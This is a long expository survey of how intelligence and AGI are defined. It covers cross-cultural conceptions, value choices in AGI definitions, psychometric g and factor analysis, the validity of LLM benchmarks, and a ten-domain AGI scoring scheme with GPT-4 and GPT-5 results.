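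Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and he does not want people to give up the word. The history seems most useful for showing which parts of the concept need independent support. For example, Terman and Maud Merrill revised the test in 1937 and dropped some trial questions that showed large differences between boys and girls, because they thought such questions were probably unfair. They made no similar adjustment for race or social class. If boys and girls then had similar average scores, this was partly a result of that decision about fairness. The use of a single number needs the same scrutiny, because early testers wanted one so they could rank people. Anyone who wants one for AI models should have a better reason.

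Cave also finds that writing about AI still gives intelligence its old prestige. He criticises a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Even Galton thought great achievement also took zeal and hard work. If "intelligence" means every quality behind human success, AGI will seem to have all of them by definition.

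Cave also suggests that people fear enslavement by superintelligent machines partly because Western thinkers so often said that the cleverer should rule. This may help explain why the fear is common, but whether the danger is real depends on the machines, not on why people fear them.

### What other peoples count as intelligent

Binet and Terman designed their tests around what French and American schoolchildren could do. When psychologists ask people elsewhere what makes someone intelligent, the answers often include qualities that such tests leave out.

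*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in a village in rural Kenya among the Luo people, whose language expresses intelligence mainly through four words. *Rieko* is knowledge and skill, *luoro* is respect, *paro* is roughly initiative, and *winjo* is an understanding of how to handle practical problems. Peers, teachers and other adults in the community rated the village's children on these qualities. The researchers compared the ratings with the children's scores on Western ability tests and their school results in English and mathematics. The four concepts formed two groups, cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Only the ratings for *rieko*, and for cognitive competence as a whole, were associated with higher test scores and better school results.

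*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports a related study of 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya. Most children there have parasitic infections at any given time, and villagers value knowledge of the herbal medicines that treat them. Children who knew more about these medicines did no better on academic measures, and on some they did significantly worse, even after the researchers allowed for family background. Sternberg suggests that time spent on schoolwork may come at the expense of practical skills, and vice versa.

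The test measured what children knew about local plants, and a brilliant doctor from another continent might fail it. So the result is better evidence of what the children had spent their time learning than of how well they could learn. It does show that someone who judged these children by their schoolwork alone would miss knowledge that their neighbours had good reason to value.

Yang and Sternberg (1997), in *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, asked people in Taiwan to describe an intelligent person. In a second study, people rated the resulting attributes by how often intelligent people show them or by how important they are. The frequency ratings produced five factors: general cognitive ability, understanding other people, understanding oneself, intellectual self-promotion (roughly, a readiness to display one's cleverness) and intellectual self-effacement (roughly,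 a readiness to hold it back). The importance ratings produced only four, so even within one study the structure depended on the question.

Ideas of intelligence differ between cultures. According to *Is non conformity weird*, the Chewa word closest to intelligence in rural Zambia, *nzelu*, covers both intellectual ability and social responsibility, while people in Kokwet, Kenya, treat helpfulness and obedience as central to their idea of intelligence, *ngom*. *Human abilities* describes a Taoist ideal that includes humility and freedom from conventional standards of judgement. *Cultural Perceptions of Human Intelligence* (2014) cites research in Uganda in which some groups disapproved of mental speed, although many Western tests give extra marks for it.

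When Sternberg and colleagues asked Americans the same kind of question in a 1981 study, the answers included social competence along with verbal ability and practical problem-solving. The gap is therefore partly between people who write tests and those who don't, rather than simply between the West and everyone else.

Relativists conclude from such findings that intelligence is whatever a culture values as intelligent. Universalists reply that people everywhere share certain basic abilities, which develop differently in different surroundings. The Luo study gives the universalists some support, since villagers tended to give higher *rieko* ratings to the children who did better on the Western tests. Translation is also a problem. *Nzelu* covers much of what English speakers divide among wisdom, cleverness and responsibility, so a study of "the Chewa conception of intelligence" may be a study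 of a word with a wider meaning. In Taiwan the usual term for artificial intelligence contains *zhihui*, which also means wisdom, but shops there use the same word for smartphones, so it does not always imply wisdom.

Restricting general intelligence to cognitive abilities may therefore be reasonable, but it is a choice. Anyone who claims to cover the human range of abilities should explain why tact and responsibility do not count. A wider concept would not always be harder for AI to meet. Chatbots might do rather well by the standards of *ngom*, since companies train them to be helpful and to follow instructions.

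In *AI begins and thrives with the humanities*, the philosopher Elvis Imafidon draws on African philosophy for the idea of "ecocentric intelligence", in which people, animals, trees, ancestors and now AI all contribute to what a community knows. He wants people to judge AI mainly by whether it helps that wider community flourish. This is a standard for good AI rather than for general intelligence, because a narrow system that only forecast floods could meet it.

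### A label for what helped our ancestors

Two archaeologists, Desmond and Haslam, compare intelligence with beauty and conclude that the search for AGI misses the point. Their argument, in *What is intelligent life?*, rests on human evolution. They regard intelligence as a label for a collection of separate traits that helped human ancestors to survive. These traits appeared at very different times. Tool use probably goes back about seven million years, to the last ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. Some kind of speech probably began between two million and 500,000 years ago, and writing is less than 10,000 years old. Evolution favoured people who could recognise such traits in others, because they knew whom to copy, befriend or marry. The traits nearly always occur together in modern humans, so people take them for one thing.

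Desmond and Haslam think that people judge behaviour to be intelligent when it surprises them. People are impressed when a California ground squirrel chews discarded snakeskin and rubs it on its fur to disguise its scent, but not when it freezes in front of a car, although both are inflexible behaviours that usually protect squirrels from predators. Once observers understand how an animal or a machine does something, they are less surprised and stop calling it intelligent, as they did with chess programs.

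The conclusion about AGI does not follow from this account of how people come to use the word, though the account may well be right. Every label is a human invention. "Poison" is even relative to human bodies, since some animals can safely eat things that would kill a person, but death caps are still dangerous for people to eat.

Desmond and Haslam's own comparisons also support different conclusions. They mention phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was in everything that burns. Phlogiston does not exist, so nobody could make it. But they also compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but visible only to someone at the right angle to the sun and the water. People can make a rainbow with a garden hose on a sunny day. If intelligence is like that, its dependence on a human point of view is no obstacle to building it.

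Separate origins also do not show that the traits are unconnected now, since the parts of the eye evolved at different times and still work together. Biologists changed their expectations when they found that *Portia*, a jumping spider, can plan a complicated route to its prey and follow that route after losing sight of the target. But as Desmond and Haslam themselves point out, the spider had been doing this all along. A machine's ability to plan would likewise not depend on whether people expected it.

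Their argument does support a narrower warning about short tests such as Turing's imitation game, which rely on one ability as a sign of others. Experience with people does not show that this sign is reliable in machines. A person who speaks fluently can almost certainly also plan dinner, because humans tend to have both abilities, but a sea otter that uses tools may be unable to count, and a chatbot that converses well may plan badly.

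### Whose values go into a definition?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) reviewed influential definitions of AGI and human-level AI and sorted the choices people had made in writing them. The options are often matters of emphasis, and a definition can combine them.

| What the definer has to decide | One option | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks matter | Paid work | Anything people value |
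| Whether a body matters | Mental tasks only | Physical tasks too, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Process or outcome | Any method that gets results | Human-like processes |
| Generality | Competence in many domains | Matching what human intelligence achieves, whatever the mix of abilities |
| Whose intelligence | One person or one model | A group, or all of humanity |
| Test conditions | Working alone | Working among other people or systems |
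| Goals | Skill at reaching any given goal | Judging which goals are worth pursuing as well |
| Measurement | Only what researchers can test now | Qualities that nobody can yet test |
| Benchmarks | Emphasis on what LLMs do well | Arithmetic and logic as requirements |
| The g factor | Look for an equivalent in machines | Treat it as too doubtful to import |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that none of these choices is purely technical. Intelligence is an evaluative concept, and AGI is also a technology that companies are trying to build, so a definition can influence which research gets money. The row about goals is an example. Many AI researchers count a system as intelligent if it is good at achieving its objectives, whatever they are. On that view, a machine that was very good at filling the world with paperclips would be highly intelligent. If intelligence includes judging goals,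 the same machine lacks something important, and a more intelligent one might refuse to pursue that goal. People may choose between these definitions based on whether they want machines that can refuse.

Even definitions meant to be neutral end up with values in them. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* set out to give researchers a common language, but it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. It also rejects one economic test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because the test might encourage dangerous systems. That is a sensible worry about safety, but a neutral vocabulary would not need to account for it.

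Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose, as a remedy, giving a say to the people whom AI will affect. They compare the problem to the UN climate panel's reports, where developed countries supply 89% of government comments on the summary for policymakers. Publishing the panel's methods does little for people who lack the training to work out what a different choice would have meant. The paper suggests methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every definition.

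Scholars in these fields sometimes confuse what AGI is with what anyone should build. Chemists can define a nerve agent exactly without recommending that anyone make it, and treaties rely on such definitions. The two questions are harder to separate for AGI because companies announce it as their goal, so changing the definition may change what they attempt. But a citizens' assembly is better able to judge whether a society wants a machine than whether the machine meets a given definition.

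Including outsiders can still improve a definition, because they know things that experts don't. The paper cites research on community forestry groups in India and Nepal. These groups often admitted one member per household, usually a man, although women were the main users of the forests. Excluding women made the groups less effective as well as less fair. Similarly, people who look after children or elderly relatives could tell those defining AGI which abilities that work requires.

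The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the very comparison of AI with humans. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls questioning Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of "superhuman" AI, at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the word "superhuman" hides what people value most about being human, and that Bengio could argue for regulating dangerous systems without using it.

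Vallor is right that outperforming people at tasks does not make something more than a person. A forklift has superhuman strength, but nobody considers it a higher being. The word "superhuman" can be harmless when a speaker names the ability, as in this example, so her objection is most useful against unqualified uses. Anyone who defines superintelligence as outperforming people in nearly all domains should say whether those domains include comforting a friend or judging a moral dilemma. If they do, the definition should specify whether good performance is enough or whether the system must also feel something, which task scores cannot establish.

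### Plays, poems and an alien ocean

Scholars of literature and the arts have mostly offered to help build AI or judge it. At the 2020 conference on AGI, one contributor suggested that researchers had borrowed enough from biology and mathematics and should look for new designs in the humanities, including play-acting, metaphor, music and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A poet uses metaphor to apply what readers know about one subject to another. Readers build up their understanding of a novel from its chapters and use that understanding to interpret each chapter. A machine that could do these things would have some of the flexibility that narrow AI lacks.

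As advice to engineers, this is out of date. LLMs learned to handle metaphors and play characters from vast amounts of text, without anyone programming a theory of either. But play-acting has turned out to describe them well. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) discusses a proposal that an LLM first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, a tester who sees a model blunder has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or is playing a character who lacks it, much as a spectator might wonder about Ryle's clown.

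Hemment, Kommers and colleagues (2025) still want to change how engineers build AI. Their white paper, *Doing AI Differently*, led from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Edinburgh, calls for "interpretive AI" that can offer several valid perspectives where current systems tend to give a single, seemingly objective answer. They link the industry's reliance on a few similar designs to stagnating performance, but the performance of 2026's models has disproved this. They make a stronger complaint about measurement, arguing that people have let "intelligence" mean whatever is easy to quantify, and that ordinary benchmarks fail where there is no agreed right answer.

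Literature teachers have long had to assess interpretations of poems without an answer key. Examiners can mark an essay by how well its reading fits the text and how well the student defends it against other readings. They can also check how far two examiners agree. AI evaluators could use the same method to help test a system against a definition of intelligence that includes interpretation, but they could not use it to decide whether the definition should include interpretation.

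In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of the Humanities*, Duch (2024) expects AI to help the humanities more than the humanities help AI, because modern cultures have become too complex for human scholars to understand. That may be true of research on culture, but even building a system that had read every book would not settle whether reading well is part of general intelligence.

Fiction can contribute more directly to a definition of general intelligence by supplying cases that the people defining it have not considered. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), scientists study an ocean that covers a distant planet. It forms enormous structures and eventually sends the scientists human-like visitors, but generations of research have not revealed what, if anything, it is thinking. Pierucci and colleagues use the ocean to introduce the hypothesis that an LLM may organise the world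 by distinctions for which humans have no concept. This would be stranger than the other ways an AI could be alien, such as having abilities that exceed human ones, goals that differ from ours, or ideas that people would not have thought of but can understand. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside a model, alter it and record how the model's behaviour changed, and still be unable to say what it distinguished.

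The paper supports this with a mathematical argument that a model's internal states allow more distinctions than finite descriptions can name. There are also more real numbers than anyone could name, but that does not show that any particular calculation needs an unnameable one. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use such distinctions.

The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* is a useful test for definitions of AGI. It would probably fail the human-based ones, since nobody could give it an exam, it does no paid work, and its processes seem nothing like a person's. Yet many of the scientists in the novel think it is intelligent, partly because it appears to correct the planet's orbit around two suns, which should be unstable. Readers who find this persuasive are judging the ocean by what it achieves in its own surroundings, so they already accept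 some evidence of intelligence that doesn't depend on resemblance to humans. Others may think, as some of the scientists do, that the ocean is only a very complicated natural process.

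## What does psychology mean by general intelligence?

Psychologists who work with test scores usually mean something more specific by general intelligence than competence across many tasks. They start from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The g factor summarises this tendency. If it reflects something real, psychologists have better grounds for giving people a single score than athletics officials have for converting decathlon results into points and adding them up.

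### How researchers extract a factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how well they could tell musical notes apart, and found positive correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

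Scores on the tests that psychologists usually give almost always correlate positively with one another. This didn't have to be the case. Time spent on vocabulary can't be spent on arithmetic, so people who are good at one might have been worse at the other. Sternberg found signs of such a trade-off among the Kenyan children who knew most about herbal medicine.

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle-solving. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. A researcher doing factor analysis looks for one unseen variable, called a factor, that would account for all three correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings.

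That is enough to work out the loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel out, leaving the square of vocabulary's loading, so vocabulary's loading is 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 then gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Their product is 0.42, which matches the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles.

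Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of just under 50%. The rest comes from what is specific to each test and from chance influences such as a bad night's sleep. In real test batteries, g typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation.

A meaningful check of the single-factor idea needs at least four tests, because one factor can explain almost any three positive correlations. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. If it instead correlates 0.50 with puzzles, perhaps because both involve shapes, the two tests share something beyond the general factor. Psychologists then add a narrower factor, such as spatial ability.

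Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the total variation as possible. It does not separate the variation the tests share from the variation specific to each one. For the same three tests, the first component accounts for about 66% of the variation, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

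### What explains the correlations?

The g factor describes differences among people. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of its best-known defenders, thought it was a mistake to regard g as a psychological process. Gignac and Szodorai explain his point by comparing g with the basic facts about memory that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered by studying only himself. Nobody could discover g by studying one person. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no g, although people could still reason as well as they do now.

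Cars provide a rough comparison. Cars that accelerate fast also tend to have good brakes and stereos, because buyers who pay more expect all of them. A statistician could extract a factor of general car quality from these correlations, but it would not correspond to any part of the car.

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how test scores could correlate without any general ability. In his model, a mind has thousands of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If vocabulary draws on 64% of the elements, arithmetic on 49% and puzzles on 36%, the selections overlap by chance, and the expected correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, as in the earlier example. A single factor would fit these correlations perfectly, even though the model has no general ability.

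In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child who reads well picks up more knowledge, and knowing more makes the next book easier. In their model each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and other abilities raise the level it finally reaches. With only two abilities, *x* and *y*, growth stops when

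*x* = *K*ₓ + *My* and *y* = *K*ᵧ + *Mx*,

where *K*ₓ and *K*ᵧ are the separate limits and *M* is the amount of help. Suppose the limits vary equally from person to person and are completely unrelated. The finished abilities then correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²). If *M* is 0.3, the correlation is about 0.55, with no common cause behind it.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces the pattern. Thomson and van der Maas can accept the pattern while rejecting the idea that a single capacity produces it.

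Defenders of g as a real cause have looked for something basic enough to affect every kind of thinking. Spearman suggested mental energy. Jensen emphasised the speed and efficiency of the nervous system, and thought it "inescapable" that some general property of the brain caused the correlations between mental tests. Some evidence for this view comes from inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to tell which of two lines is longer. A typical adult needs about 45 milliseconds. People who need less tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about −0.5, and schooling seems unlikely to explain that.

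Gignac and Szodorai also cite a study in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On occasions when a person did unusually well on tests of working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, they also tended to do well on tests of remembering events and lists. Gignac and Szodorai take this as a sign that g is a plausible feature of individual minds as well as of populations. The result is suggestive, but tiredness could produce the same pattern, and the causes of a person's day-to-day changes may differ from the causes of differences between people.

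The g factor also predicts success at school and work, as well as health. This shows that the scores are useful, but not that g causes these outcomes, just as a share index can predict unemployment without causing it. A better argument is that different test batteries produce nearly identical g factors, with correlations above 0.95. This rules out the possibility that g depends on one psychologist's choice of questions. Thomson could still reply that large, varied selections of tests would all draw on much the same elements.

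Mutualism has its own difficulty, which is explaining the results of memory training. If abilities help each other to grow, training one should also improve others. Two students who practised recalling strings of digits for about 250 hours raised their limits to 68 and 82, where most adults manage about seven, and one later reached 106. But people who train on digits generally do not improve at other mental tasks, and in one experiment they did not even improve at recalling letters. Van der Maas could answer that abilities help each other over years of childhood, and that learning a trick for memorising digits is not the growth of an ability. No result so far has settled the dispute.

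### A map of abilities, with or without a summit

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory takes its name from three psychologists. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from the knowledge they have built up. John Horn extended Cattell's list of abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data, in which he arranged abilities in three levels.

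| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | What all the abilities share | g |
| Broad | Groups of related abilities, 17 of them in a 2018 revision | Fluid reasoning, verbal knowledge, working memory, visual processing, processing speed |
| Narrow | Skills close to particular tests | Finding a rule from examples, vocabulary, memory span, reading comprehension |

Psychologists build the hierarchy from the bottom up. People who are good at finding the rule in a series of shapes are usually good at reasoning with quantities, so psychologists group both skills under fluid reasoning. Broad abilities such as fluid reasoning also correlate with each other, typically at 0.60 to 0.65, and g represents what they share.

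The theory's founders disagreed about whether it should include the top level, g. Carroll thought it should, while Horn preferred a set of related broad abilities with nothing above them. Researchers who keep g disagree about whether it affects test scores through the broad abilities or alongside them. Others favour a network in which narrow abilities influence one another, as in mutualism.

Even the list of broad abilities is still changing. Psychologists treated learning information and retrieving it from memory as one broad ability until they split the two in the 2018 revision, and they have several times reclassified a test that involves recalling a short story. The list includes smell and touch, which few intelligence tests cover, but no broad ability for judging which goals are worth pursuing. CHC is best understood as a careful summary of correlations among the tests psychologists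 have devised, so it is a weaker guide to abilities that nobody has tested. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have nonetheless turned it into a score for AGI.

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed a different list in *Frames of Mind* (1983), with seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, a naturalist's skill at recognising plants and animals. A candidate must meet eight criteria, which include a basis in the brain and recognition across cultures. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024) recall that people write to Gardner almost weekly to nominate others, such as humour or cooking. They call inventing candidates "a parlor game" and say the serious work is showing that a new one is distinct.

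Gardner's own candidates do not clearly meet that requirement. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The tests of linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal ability all had substantial loadings on a general factor. Bodily skill was much less closely related to it. Gardner objected that most of the tests really measured language and logic. That is a reasonable complaint about a particular test, such as one of interpersonal skill. But his theory needs better tests that show the intelligences are as independent as he claims, and its supporters have not produced convincing ones.

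He also relied on cases in which brain damage destroys one ability and spares others. These cases show that abilities are separable, though they can still be correlated. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but someone can break an arm and still walk. The theory's lasting value may be as a reminder that musicians and dancers do things worth calling intelligent. This is a point about what the word "intelligent" should cover, so it doesn't depend on how test scores correlate.

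### Would the same test measure the same thing in a machine?

A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is said to measure. A spelling test in tiny print would fail as a measure of spelling if it mostly detected poor eyesight. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies two long-established requirements to AI. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a model's score on one set of mathematics problems predicts its score on a history quiz as well as it predicts its score on other mathematics problems, researchers have little reason to say the problems measure mathematical ability in particular.

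AI benchmarks do better on the first requirement than on the second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and an only slightly lower 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

A test can also be valid for one population and not for another. Measurement invariance holds when people with equal ability have equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test written in difficult English lacks it, because a newcomer to the language may do worse than a native speaker who is no better at arithmetic. Statisticians check whether the tests form the same factors with the same loadings in both groups, and whether members of the two groups with the same underlying ability get the same average score on each test. If those scores differ, comparing the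 groups' averages is misleading.

Psychologists validated their tests on people, whose memories are limited and who mostly haven't seen the questions before. Recalling a string of digits tests a person's memory, but an LLM can refer back to the digits because they remain in the text it is processing. A perfect score is therefore very weak evidence of what else the LLM can do.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten LLMs adapted versions of three tests designed for people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven human volunteers scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero when the harder version was presented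 as pictures. In one comparison, adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information. A low score on this test therefore suggests forgetfulness in a person, but in these models it suggests trouble using information they already had.

On a visual reasoning test, people did much better with pictures than with a version made of letters and symbols, while the models generally did better with text. Newer models may well have overcome their difficulty with pictures, but a psychologist would still need new evidence about what the test measures in those models.

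The CHC categories may not apply to machines either. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) looked for four of CHC's broad abilities in the scores of 591 LLMs. Reading and writing merged with specialist knowledge into one factor, and a general factor accounted for most of the remaining pattern. This is some evidence against applying the human categories to machines, but the study used only 12 tests, and a larger and more varied set might have separated reading and writing from specialist knowledge.

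### Intelligence or achievement?

Gignac and Szodorai think that many AI tests measure the wrong thing because the models have practised. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. For an artificial system, they replace those processes with computational algorithms. Achievement is what someone has learned to do through instruction or practice, and expertise is an exceptionally high level of it. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has shown achievement, because candidates are expected to study for it. But an intelligence test no longer measures intelligence properly if the person taking it has studied the answers.

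They illustrate this with Raven's matrices, a puzzle test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. In one study, people who took the test three times, about 45 days apart, got roughly two more of the 36 questions right each time. Later research suggested that they had got used to the format or found better ways of taking the test, not that their reasoning had improved. AI researchers, by contrast, have often trained systems on large numbers of such puzzles and then tested them on more of the same. Benchmark questions may also have appeared in LLMs' training text. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that there was more evidence of artificial achievement than of artificial intelligence.

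The distinction is good, but their verdict is out of date. Nobody can memorise the answer to an unsolved problem, so the Navier–Stokes proof meets the novelty requirement, and a formal check is about as objective as scoring gets. They could call the proof expertise, because the model had seen so much mathematics in training. But mathematicians also train for years before they solve famous problems, and people do not usually take this to mean that intelligence played no part. Novelty is a matter of degree, and a test of intelligence has to specify how far a new problem must differ from old ones.

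### Is there a g factor among AI models?

Researchers can treat AI models as the people in Spearman's study and benchmarks as the tests. In an early attempt in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three related factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Most later studies have found one dominant factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the group's capabilities index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into a single score.

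| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on the main factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the variation that the factors explain |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after allowing for release date |

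The percentages are not comparable in detail, because the researchers used different methods and very different collections of models. Still, they are mostly higher than the usual figures for people, partly because AI models improve so quickly. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, in a sample that mixes models from 2023 and 2025, the newer ones will do better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main component shrank from 90% to 77% but remained large.

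Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A revised analysis that adjusts for size, and for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, replaces the dominant factor with three that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. But adjusting only for the levelling off produced almost the same three factors, so that adjustment seems to account for most of the change. Removing the effect of size from each test's scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, still about the level found in people. And if larger models are better at everything because they are larger, size may be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative to it.

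The samples raise more serious doubts. Kearns's models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and warn that many are modified copies of a few originals. Treating them as independent means counting the same originals repeatedly. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and favoured a general factor together with a separate factor for each benchmark, but some questions were still more closely related than this structure could explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports one general factor that left some patterns unexplained. After accounting for that factor, models that did better on a test of common sense tended to do worse on one about popular misconceptions.

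The general factor may also be getting weaker. In Krakauer's analysis, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies began to build models in different ways. Each group had only seven models, so one unusual model could change these percentages a lot.

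Epoch AI also found weak evidence of specialisation. A second component, much weaker than the general one and of borderline statistical significance, favoured multi-step computer tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

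Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all, much as expensive cars have both better brakes and better stereos. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, as is the money that companies spend on specialised training material.

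A new benchmark for some unusual skill could help decide. In a deep world, models with high general scores should do well on it without having been trained for it. Such a skill is hard to identify because outsiders haven't seen the models' training data. Gignac and Szodorai suggest experiments that nobody could do on people, such as changing a system's processing speed to see whether its abilities become more or less closely related. Such experiments could also help test theories about human g.

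They go further and propose defining AGI as the variation that AI systems' scores have in common. This would match the usage in psychology, where general intelligence refers to shared variation in scores rather than a high level of ability. Researchers have reported general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. By the same standard, AGI may already have existed among the 29 models of the 2023 study, most of which would impress nobody now. It would also cease to exist if only one system remained, however capable that system was. Krakauer can therefore say that AI models show general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms" without agreeing with Brockman about Astra. The way to find out whether Astra can do a wide range of tasks is to test it on them, regardless of how other models' scores correlate.

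## How does a definition of AGI built on human abilities work?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologists' map of human abilities as a checklist for machines. Under its definition, an AGI must "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and quality of its skills. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop CHC theory. Max Tegmark is also an author, although the definition produces a single number of the kind he questioned with his "athletic quotient".

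### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten domains, and a system can earn up to ten points in each. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
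| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about the plot | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
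| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own pass marks. Two of the ten points for knowledge are for science, and a model earns both by getting the top grade in two sciences on the exams that American high-school students take for college credit. Four of the points for reasoning depend on Raven's matrices, two for puzzles shown as pictures and two for puzzles described in words. In each format, a model earns no points if it does worse than the typical person, one if it does better, and two if it scores as well as the top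 tenth of people.

Some points are all or nothing. A model earns four of the points for memory retrieval only if it makes up fewer than 5% of its answers to a set of obscure factual questions, without searching the web. GPT-5 made up more than 30%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), so it earned none of them. A model that made up 6% would also earn none, so a model can improve a lot without raising its score.

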